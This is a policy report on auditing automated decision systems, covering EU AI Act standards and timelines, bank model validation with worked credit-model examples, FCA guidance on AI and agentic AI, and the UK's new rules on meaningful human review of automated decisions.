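An engineer can't tell what to test from words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently representative" and "acceptable". Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The Commission requests them, European standards organisations write them, and they take legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, and an authority that wants to challenge the provider starts from that presumption. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own tests.

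In May 2023 the Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects. The European Files lists them, including accuracy, data quality, human oversight and risk management. The organisations missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first reference to a harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities a provider must have in place. Following it creates no presumption that a tool is accurate or that its data are representative. The other standards were still in development that month, so quality management, which a governance audit would examine,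 is the only part of the high-risk duties that has a harmonised standard for now.

### How the omnibus changed the dates

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* explains that the draft tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. Companies would not have known the start date in advance, and further delays in the standards could have delayed the duties. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. They signed the final text on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July.

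| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties for systems such as chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material; a duty on older generative systems to mark their output |
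| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Lawmakers postponed the date because, in their view, standards, guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule, and keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without justification. The Commission and national authorities still began enforcing the rest of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). As of December 2026, a company that sells a hiring tool must comply with the Act's bans and the GDPR and help its staff understand AI, but it doesn't yet need a risk management system or a conformity assessment under the Act.

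The high-risk duties won't apply to a system already on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the omnibus's preamble, the date of the first sale determines whether every later copy of the same model is exempt. A provider that sells its credit-scoring tool to one bank in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged to others for years without a conformity assessment. It would also have a reason to put off a redesign that made the tool fairer, since a significant change would end the exemption. Public authorities are better protected because tools intended for them must comply by August 2030 regardless.

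Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because it mainly allowed more time. The text partly supports her view. It simplified documentation for smaller firms and trimmed some procedures, but did not change the main requirements for a credit or hiring tool.

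### The argument over private standards and self-checks

The best reason to treat decision software as a product is that the people it harms can rarely tell, a problem the Commission also raises in its overview. The provider can inspect the data and correct a fault for every bank at once. It has duties because it built and sold the tool, so it can't avoid them by claiming to be only a processor, as some suppliers in the ICO's audits did. It also has to produce evidence before anyone complains. Under these rules, the Dutch identity office, which didn't know what variables its supplier's software used, would at least have had instructions stating the tool's accuracy and limits.

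Product checks work less well for value judgements. Engineers can agree on how to calculate the share of good borrowers whom a tool underrates, but it is a political question whether a 20% share in one group is acceptable when the share in the other is 11%. The Act leaves that question to the provider and, through the standards, to private committees.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies on those committees are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. Of 143 members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% were academics and 9% came from civil society, according to a summary of the findings, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. These figures don't show how anyone voted or what they changed.

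The European Commission answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a principle of standard-setting and that the code of conduct binds every participant. Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes the group's objections that the standards bodies don't have to name the individuals involved and don't publish minutes, and that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for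 AI* (2026).

Defenders of the system have better arguments than the code of conduct. Companies know how the software works, and a committee without them would probably write standards that nobody could apply, though the need for expertise doesn't justify keeping names and minutes secret. The Commission can also refuse to publish a reference to a poor standard. If standards are late or don't deal properly with fundamental rights, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" with the same legal effect, so a public body would make the choice. But the omnibus lists common specifications among the things that were late, so in July 2026 this was still only a possibility.

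Providers that check their own tools have a conflict of interest, since failing a tool means losing the sale. Outside assessment wouldn't entirely remove the conflict, because providers choose and pay notified bodies, just as employers in New York choose and pay bias auditors. It would still be stricter than New York's system, since a public authority must approve notified bodies and can withdraw its approval.

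For hiring and credit tools, the main protection is the chance that an authority will check the provider's work afterwards. The Act allows an authority to pick self-assessed tools at random, ask for the test data and recalculate the figures in the documentation, but it doesn't set how many tools the authority must examine.

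## Financial supervisors: model validation and supervised testing, 2011–2026

Banks were checking their decision models long before the ICO began its audit framework. They use models to decide whom to lend to, what interest to charge and how much capital to hold against losses, and a bad model can lose them a lot of money. In April 2011 two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It became the standard account of model validation, the independent review of a model inside a financial firm.

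Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. The review of conceptual soundness checked whether the model's design, assumptions and data made sense for its purpose. Ongoing monitoring checked whether the model still worked as customers and markets changed. Outcomes analysis compared the model's predictions with what later happened.

The supervisors also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough independence to be objective, enough expertise to find a model's faults and enough standing in the bank to make developers fix them. This partly deals with a conflict of interest that also arises in the EU's internal checks, where a provider assesses its own product. A bank's validators work for the company that owns the model, but they should not have built it, and the bank bears the losses if they approve a bad one. They can return to the same model for years, whereas the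 ICO's auditors have a few days.

### Validating one credit model

Suppose a bank has built a model that predicts whether a borrower will default within a year, and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. The validator first compares the bank's ledger, which lists 50,000 past loans, with the file the developers used, which has only 47,600. The bank had sold the other 2,400 loans to debt collectors, and 1,800 of those borrowers had defaulted. The developers' file contains 1,904 defaults, a rate of 4%. With the missing loans, the rate is 7.4%. The developers could not have found this mistake by testing the model on part of the same file, because the test data would have been missing the same loans.

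The validator then checks the model's conceptual soundness. The model assigns a lower risk to customers who have recently phoned the bank. A phone call has no obvious bearing on whether someone will repay, so the validator asks the lending staff about it. They explain that the bank ran a payment-holiday scheme by phone during those years, and that callers avoided default because the bank suspended their payments. The scheme has ended, so the pattern is unlikely to continue. A validator who relied only on statistical tests might have kept this factor because it improved the model's predictions of past loans.

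When a model has hundreds of inputs, nobody can question each one this way. The validator can instead build a simple formula from a few well-understood facts and compare its results with the model's. If the formula does nearly as well, the bank has to decide whether the model's small gain in accuracy justifies losing an explanation that staff can check.

Before launch, the validator tests the model on loans that the developers did not use. The out-of-sample test uses loans from the same years as the training data. The out-of-time test uses loans from later years and is usually harder, because the economy and the bank's customers have changed. After the developers correct the data and remove the phone calls, the model passes both tests and the bank starts to use it.

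A year later the validator can carry out a back-test, comparing the predictions with the real defaults on 10,000 loans:

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 44 | 1.1% |
| B | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 96 | 3.2% |
| C | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | 168 | 8.4% |
| D | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 170 | 17.0% |

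More people defaulted than the model predicted in every band. To see whether chance could explain this, the validator divides each excess by the amount of random variation to expect, where *n* is the number of loans and *p* the predicted rate:

*z* = (actual defaults − expected defaults) ÷ √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

For band D this is 50 ÷ √(1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 4.9. It is 4.5 for band C and about 0.6 for bands A and B. A value above 2 is unusual, so the model appears too optimistic about its riskier borrowers. However, the formula assumes that borrowers default independently, and in a recession many people lose their jobs at once. The validator should therefore check what happened to the economy before concluding that the model is at fault.

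The model still ranks the bands correctly, since each has a higher default rate than the one before. A measure that depends only on ranking, such as the area under the curve that recruitment suppliers reported to the ICO, could therefore look as good as before, and the bank would not learn from it that band D had passed its 15% limit.

Defaults take up to a year to appear, so lenders also look for earlier signs of drift. A common one is the population stability index, which compares the share of borrowers in each band now with the share when the model was new:

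index = sum over the bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The shares in the table are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If this year's shares are 25%, 30%, 25% and 20%, the four terms are 0.070, 0, 0.011 and 0.069, and the index is about 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means little has changed and one over 0.25 means a major change. This value falls between the two, so the validator would investigate. The index shows only that the borrowers are different, and the model may still predict the new ones well.

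The quickest fix is to raise the predicted risk for everyone in band D to 17%, but the bank would then refuse all of them, although 83% of such borrowers repaid. This fix would also be wrong if the model had underestimated the risk for only some of them. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 loans came through brokers, with 122 defaults, and 400 came through branches, with 48 defaults. The branch customers defaulted at the predicted rate of 12%, and the broker customers at about 20%. The bank should raise the predicted risk only for broker loans and keep lending to people like the branch customers.

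The same breakdown by sex or ethnicity would show whether a given score meant the same risk for each group, which the ICO calls equal calibration. The three parts of validation do not require the bank to do this. A validator looks for errors that lose money, and a model can be profitable and accurate overall while underrating a small group of reliable borrowers.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

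On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7 and replaced it with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but is less strict about how banks should carry them out.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In 2011 they wanted banks to review each model at least once a year, but they now leave the timing to the bank. A bank may use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, provided that it tells the people concerned about the limitations and considers controls such as a cap on the model's use. The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on how the bank is organised. This is reasonable, since a separate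 department can still do careless work, but supervisors will find it harder to verify rigour than to check which department a validator reports to.

The biggest change is in enforcement. Under the text, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. Validation therefore depends largely on the bank's own interest in avoiding losses. That interest is strong for a model that prices mortgages, but weaker for one whose mistakes mostly harm the applicants it rejects.

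The definition of model risk also narrowed, from the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models in 2011 to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences in 2026. Under the new definition, wrongly refusing a borrower counts as model risk only if it costs the bank money. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models.

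The new guidance covers ordinary statistical models and most machine learning, but not simple rule-based software, generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The agencies considered generative and agentic AI too new and fast-changing, and told banks to choose suitable controls themselves. So if a language model summarises an applicant's bank statements for a credit-scoring model, the guidance covers only the scoring model. A careful validator would still check the summary as input data, because a mistake in it could lead to a refusal even if the scoring model worked perfectly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy KPMG, reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

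The UK's equivalent dates from May 2023 and took effect a year later. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, set out five principles. Banks should:

- identify their models and classify them by risk
- have clear governance, with board responsibility
- develop, implement and use models soundly
- validate them independently
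- limit the use of models that perform poorly, or adjust their results

The principles apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. They are not tied to a particular technology, so they can cover a neural network as well as a formula with five variables. The PRA has not rewritten them. According to RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026), the Bank and the PRA told the government in April 2026 that they would build on the existing principles.

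Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes roundtables that the PRA held in late 2025 with new banks, large international banks and insurers. The participants saw no immediate need for rules on AI. Separate sessions with chief risk officers covered how to apply the model-risk principles, including explainability, data quality and monitoring. Firms' views help show which parts of the principles are hard to apply, but not whether the principles protect borrowers.

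Canada has gone further than the United States in applying model validation to AI. Its banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. Canadian institutions will therefore have to include AI tools in the same inventory and review process as their credit models, while American supervisors leave out the newest kinds of AI.

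### When the bank buys the model

The US agencies say the principles still apply even when a supplier refuses to give a bank its code, training data or methods. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, the data used to build it and its performance, and should monitor the results itself.

The bank can run the back-test above without the supplier's help, because it has both the scores and the defaults. But if the model had been bought in, the bank could not have discovered the missing loans or the phone calls, because those faults were visible only in the developers' files. For a new product with no record of defaults, the bank would have to rely almost entirely on the supplier's word.

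The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, surveyed 118 firms on their use of AI. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms already used AI, up from 58% two years earlier. A third of all uses came from outside suppliers, and 17% involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Nearly half of the firms that used AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's news report on the survey, *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

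That last figure is worrying, but it comes from firms' self-assessments. A bank may report a partial understanding because good validators have told it what they can't check, while a less careful bank may believe it understands a model because nobody has asked whether it does. The figures are also two years old. The regulators opened a new voluntary survey in 2026 that also covers generative and agentic AI, with results expected by the end of the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. Concern about suppliers has continued, and the FCA warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers in guidance issued in October 2026, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

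### Customer outcomes and named managers

The FCA has no rulebook for AI and doesn't plan to write one. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the regulator relies instead on existing requirements: the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and its expectations on governance, controls and operational resilience.

The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which is a different test from validation. A validator who found the fault in band D would ask how far the predictions were out. Under the Consumer Duty, the bank would also have to consider the 50 extra people who defaulted on loans it might not have made with a better model. It would have to consider whether refused applicants understood the decision and whether customers in difficulty got suitable help. The duty also covers tools outside a bank's definition of a model,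 such as a chatbot that explains loan terms.

The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of a firm's business. When a bank breaks the rules, the FCA can take action against the manager responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager can't pass this responsibility to a supplier or to the software. The regime gives someone with authority a personal reason to read the validation report, which few audit methods in other sectors do.

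Neither regime sets a limit on error rates or on differences between groups, so a bank has to decide what a good outcome is and how to measure it. This lets the same rules apply to a mortgage model and a chatbot, but a bank may learn that its measure was inadequate only after a supervisor objects to it.

### AI Live Testing

The FCA runs AI Live Testing, which helps some firms try out AI systems before they use them widely. It proposed the scheme in April 2025 and received 67 responses from banks, insurers, AI specialists, academics and others. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the proposal had strong support, partly because respondents thought uncertainty about the rules often delayed AI projects.

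Applications for the first group closed on 15 September 2025, and work with the firms was due to start in October. The FCA's plan, as reproduced by RegAlert, was for two groups of about five to ten firms each, with more if the range of proposed uses justified it. The FCA promised an evaluation report at the end of a process of about 12 months.

FOW (2026), a trade publication, distinguishes live testing from the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms computing power, data and tools for experiments. In live testing, a firm runs its system in real conditions with the regulator's support and oversight. For example, a lender could use a new model on a small share of applications, keep its old process for the rest, and compare refusals, complaints and overrides between the two. Complaints and overrides depend on how customers and staff react, so laboratory tests can't measure them.

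Live testing is closer to a technical or empirical audit than anything else the FCA does with AI, and it takes place early enough to change the system. But 10 to 20 firms are a small part of the industry, and they volunteered, as did the recruitment suppliers that the ICO audited. The tests could show which measures work and what a supervisor should ask for, but not how well lenders in general check their models. The evaluation would be most useful if it reported results for customers, such as how many applicants the firms wrongly refused, as well as the firms' opinions of the programme.

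### The guidance of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. The examples in its *AI in financial services* (2026) come from its contact with industry, its supervision of firms, and its testing programmes, including AI Live Testing. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the guidance mainly covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

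The FCA has used the same format in other areas of supervision. It suits subjects where the right control depends on the use, because a firm can compare its own practice with a described case. It is less useful to an examiner who needs a criterion. If the FCA praises a lender in an example for monitoring outcomes for vulnerable customers, another lender still has to work out how often to check and how large a difference should make it stop.

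The examples create no new rules, but Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. If supervisors ask every firm for such a comparison, the examples will work much like the ICO's lists of controls.

### Expectations for AI agents

If a customer asks an AI agent to find the cheapest credit, the agent could compare lenders, fill in the application and accept an offer, rather than only recommend a loan. On the day the FCA published the October guidance, PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the regulator was also planning a framework for such systems. It would cover an agent's identity, the authority delegated to it, accountability and the execution of transactions.

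The first expectations followed on 24 November in the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The most concrete point concerns authorisation, the permission a company needs to carry on regulated financial business. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that some products may need authorisation from the start and others later, as they gain new abilities. The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions quickly and on a large scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need permission and consider how resilient their own platforms are.

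An app that lists the interest rates of ten lenders might need no permission. If an update lets it apply for the cheapest loan, its developer may have begun to arrange credit, perhaps without realizing that it is acting as a financial company. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about technology companies generally. A check before launch would miss the change, so an examiner would need a record of what the app could do and when.

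Regulated firms and their senior managers keep their obligations when the firms use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. For the loan-seeking agent, the limits could be a maximum amount, a maximum interest rate and a rule that the customer must approve the final contract. These are easier to audit than a credit score. An examiner can set the maximum amount at £2,000, offer the agent a £3,000 loan on excellent terms, and see whether it accepts.

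Responsibility is harder to settle when several companies are involved. If the agent misstates a customer's income and the bank's model then approves a loan she can't afford, the fault could lie with the developer, the bank or both, and each will hold only part of the record. Other regulators have an interest too. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the forum's four members will work together on them.

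### Complaints that the rules are unclear

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury over their approach to AI. It recommended that by the end of the year the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance on how its existing rules apply to AI. Latham & Watkins reports that firms welcomed the absence of new AI rules but struggled to apply the existing ones to untested situations.

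*FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission from the industry body TheCityUK, asks for clarity on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, particularly where a firm depends on unregulated technology suppliers. Some members wanted non-binding worked scenarios, while others wanted any clarification to address clearly defined problems supported by evidence. The latter had some reason to be cautious, since a supervisor's examples can become requirements in practice.

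Part of the confusion comes from the number of authorities. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, counts five bodies that produced relevant material within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools. A bank that automates loan refusals may need to satisfy the PRA about the model, the FCA about the customer's treatment and the data protection regulator about the decision. The bank could use the same back-test for all three, but only the PRA, in its principles, calls for independent validation.

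The FCA has responded by explaining its existing rules rather than replacing them. The Mills Review, its review of AI in retail finance, made seven recommendations in July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime would stay unchanged, and the FCA would review the boundary of regulation within three to six months. The October guidance then met the committee's deadline. In TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, Tamara Raoufi, a director at the law firm, argues that as AI begins to act for people, the question of who is responsible "becomes harder to answer and more important to get right".

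The FCA's reliance on principles is defensible, because a rule written for credit-scoring models in 2023 might not have been useful for agents that apply for loans. But the FCA could keep the Consumer Duty as it is and still require lenders to report a few standard figures, such as predicted and actual default rates and the number of refusals overturned on review. Supervisors could then compare lenders, which they can't easily do if each lender chooses its own measures.

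Enforcement may settle some of the uncertainty. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned the FCA will act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. No one can judge that number without a description of the failings, since a missing document and a harmful credit model could each count as one. The FCA would have to base any penalty on the existing rules, and its published reasons would show firms more precisely than a set of examples can what those rules require of a model.

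## Human review and the UK's new rules on automated decisions, 2025–2026

Since 5 February 2026, UK employers, lenders and public bodies have been allowed to let software alone make most decisions about people, provided they offer four safeguards. The safeguards don't apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, so an organisation that wants to avoid them has a reason to claim that its staff review what the software recommends. An examiner has to check whether staff actually do this and whether their reviews correct mistakes.

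### From prohibition to permission

The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO's *Introduction* to its 2026 report on recruitment describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The change is not retroactive, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so Article 22 still governs a rejection made in January 2026.

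| | Article 22, before 5 February 2026 | Articles 22A to 22D, since then |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applied | Allowed with safeguards |
| Ordinary personal data | Only if necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent | Almost any lawful ground, including the organisation's legitimate interests |
| Sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
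| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a chance to contest | The same three, and information about the decision |

The wider choice of lawful grounds matters most to employers. Many employers the ICO spoke to relied on consent or contract, which the ICO considers unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment. An applicant who needs the job can't easily refuse consent, and automatic rejection isn't usually necessary for a contract because the employer can fill the vacancy without it. Some rejections that the old article probably prohibited are now lawful if the employer has a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on applicants and provides the safeguards.

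The limits on sensitive data are stricter than the table shows. Under Article 22B of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), they apply even to decisions based only partly on such data. An organisation that relies on consent must also have the person's explicit consent to use all the data behind the decision. Read literally, this rule would prevent a lender from combining an applicant's health records with her payment history in a solely automated decision if she had consented only to the use of her health records.

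Organisations also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance as in the public interest. An organisation using one of these doesn't have to weigh its purpose against the effect on people, so if software made the decision alone, nobody would have considered the person's interests at any stage.

Article 22D lets ministers add safeguards through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The regulations can also declare that a particular process does or doesn't involve a person meaningfully. A minister could use this power to stop token reviews, or to exempt a whole class of decisions by declaring a light review sufficient.

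### The four safeguards

Article 22C applies when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it

The first safeguard requires an explanation of the particular decision. In its draft guidance, the ICO interprets representations as a chance for people to give their point of view and supply anything the organisation missed. Human intervention means a review by someone trained to understand the system and authorised to change its decision. The reviewer must consider the data the software used and any new evidence from the person. To let people contest decisions, the organisation needs a route for challenges or appeals, which the ICO says need not be complicated.

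People will often use the last three safeguards together. The organisation must respond within one month, but can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. This time limit may suit a benefit claim, because the office can pay arrears. But a rejected job applicant could win a challenge after five weeks and find that somebody else had the job. An employer could avoid this by sending rejections early and settling any challenges before it holds interviews.

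The ICO also tells organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may mean that the system is performing badly. But infrequent changes don't show that it is performing well. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 540 applicants, 20 of them ask for a review, and the reviewer reverses two rejections. The other 520 may include many people who were wrongly rejected but didn't know they could ask for a review or had already found other work. To find out, an auditor would need to check a random sample of those 520 files.

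### The test of meaningful involvement

According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the March draft, the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply only if a system makes a decision about someone, the decision is significant, and nobody is meaningfully involved in making it.

The ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after some evaluation or analysis that may influence what happens to a person. For example, a lettings platform makes a decision if it evaluates a tenant's payment record and landlord ratings and then refuses a lease. Rejecting a type of card that a shop owner has chosen not to accept doesn't count as a decision by the payment system, because the owner made that decision in advance.

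The ICO applies the same reasoning to what recruiters call "kill questions", which filter out anyone who answers no when asked, for example, whether they have the right to work in the UK. This leaves a gap similar to New York's exemption for keyword searches. An employer might automatically reject everyone who hasn't worked continuously for three years, and the four safeguards would not apply. Carers and others rejected this way would have to rely on equality law and the general principle of fairness.

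For a person's involvement to be meaningful, they should:

- assess the decision at a point when they can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

A person should review every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as review. The organisation must also consider how heavily the decision relies on profiling, because a reviewer may be unable to explain or challenge a complicated profile.

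Consider a tool that scores 600 job applications, recommends 60 for interview and recommends rejecting 540. The result depends on what the recruiter does before the letters go out:

| What the recruiter does | Applicants whose cases a person meaningfully reviewed | Solely automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the shortlist without opening any application | 0 | 600 |
| Reads only the 60 recommended applications | 60 | 540 |
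| Reads those 60, and reverses a rejection only if someone complains | 60 | 540 |
| Reads those 60 and a sample of 54 rejections | 114 | 486 |
| Reads all 600 and can change any result | 600 | 0 |

A recruiter who approves the shortlist without looking at it has not made a decision. Even if she has full authority to change the list, she has considered nothing that could give her a reason to change it.

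The recruiter who reads only the recommended applications leaves the rejection of all the others to the software, even if she works hard on the ones she reads and drops 20 of the 60. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who makes the same mistake with candidates that a tool has marked red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. An auditor who read the training material or interviewed a successful applicant would have got the wrong impression of how the manager handled those rejections.

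A recruiter who can reverse any rejection is harder to classify. If she reviews rejections only after they take effect and someone complains, she may be providing the human intervention that Article 22C requires, but the original decision is no less automated. The ICO gives a similar example of a bank that sets credit limits by profiling and has staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. Checking a sample of rejections before they take effect protects only the people in the sample. The decisions fall outside Article 22C only if she uses her power to consider each application before the employer rejects anyone.

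At five minutes each, reviewing 540 applications would take 45 hours. In another of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places on its apprentice and graduate schemes. At the same speed, one person would need about 833 hours, or 22 working weeks, to read them all. Even without inspecting the software, an auditor would have reason to doubt an employer's claim that one manager reviewed them all in two weeks.

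The ICO has held this interpretation since at least 2019, when it wanted organisations to monitor reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator thought such decisions might count as solely automated. It also wanted reviewers to feel confident that they could overrule the software without being penalised. A high agreement rate alone proves little, since a reviewer should usually agree with an accurate tool. But if 54 of the 540 rejections are known to be wrong and the recruiter reverses only five, she has missed at least 49 of the mistakes.

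### When a score is itself the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in the SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain its reasoning, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

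The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank would refuse a consumer loan almost every time the applicant's score was too low. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask for an explanation from a bank that didn't know how the score worked, while the agency that did know could say it had made no decision.

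The judgment doesn't settle how strongly a company has to rely on a score. A lender that refuses 98% of people below a certain score clearly depends on it, but one that refuses 60%, after looking at income and savings, might not. An auditor could compare outcomes for applicants just above and below the threshold, and read some files where the lender departed from the score.

The ruling does not bind UK courts. The ICO defines a decision broadly enough to include some scores, but its recruitment report makes employers that rely on those scores responsible for providing the safeguards. In a case like SCHUFA, an EU applicant can demand an explanation from the company that made the score. A UK applicant may have to ask the employer, which may know only the score unless its contract obliges the supplier to help.

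### What employers told the ICO

The ICO's 2024 audits covered companies that make recruitment tools, and most of those companies said that a person made the final decision. For its next report, *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the ICO asked employers. The report draws on evidence they volunteered between March 2025 and January 2026, not on an audit or investigation.

The ICO contacted 37 employers. It found them through web searches and case studies on the websites of more than ten tool suppliers, then looked for signs of automation in the employers' privacy notices and careers pages. It held video meetings with 16 and corresponded with 21. Some demonstrated their tools, and some supplied privacy notices, data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) or other records.

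Most of the 37 employers thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 probably were. Hiring managers generally saw candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose manually whom to take forward, which the employers regarded as human involvement. But the employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

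The ICO deliberately approached companies that were likely to use the tools, so the 43% figure is not an estimate for all UK employers. It also judged the decisions from documents, conversations and demonstrations, and did not count how many rejected applications each manager had opened. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they fully automated rejections. Because respondents described their own practice, the survey could miss employers who wrongly believed that a person was involved.

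Employers that didn't recognise their decisions as solely automated had not set up the required safeguards for them. Many did have ordinary procedures for candidates to challenge a rejection and have a person look at it, which the ICO called a good basis to build on. The ICO's *Key findings* lists other weaknesses. Privacy notices were often too general or only referred to a supplier's policy. Many employers had not fully assessed whether their results were fair, although a few regularly reviewed them for bias. Some had not completed a DPIA before they began, and many of the DPIAs the ICO read lacked information the law requires.

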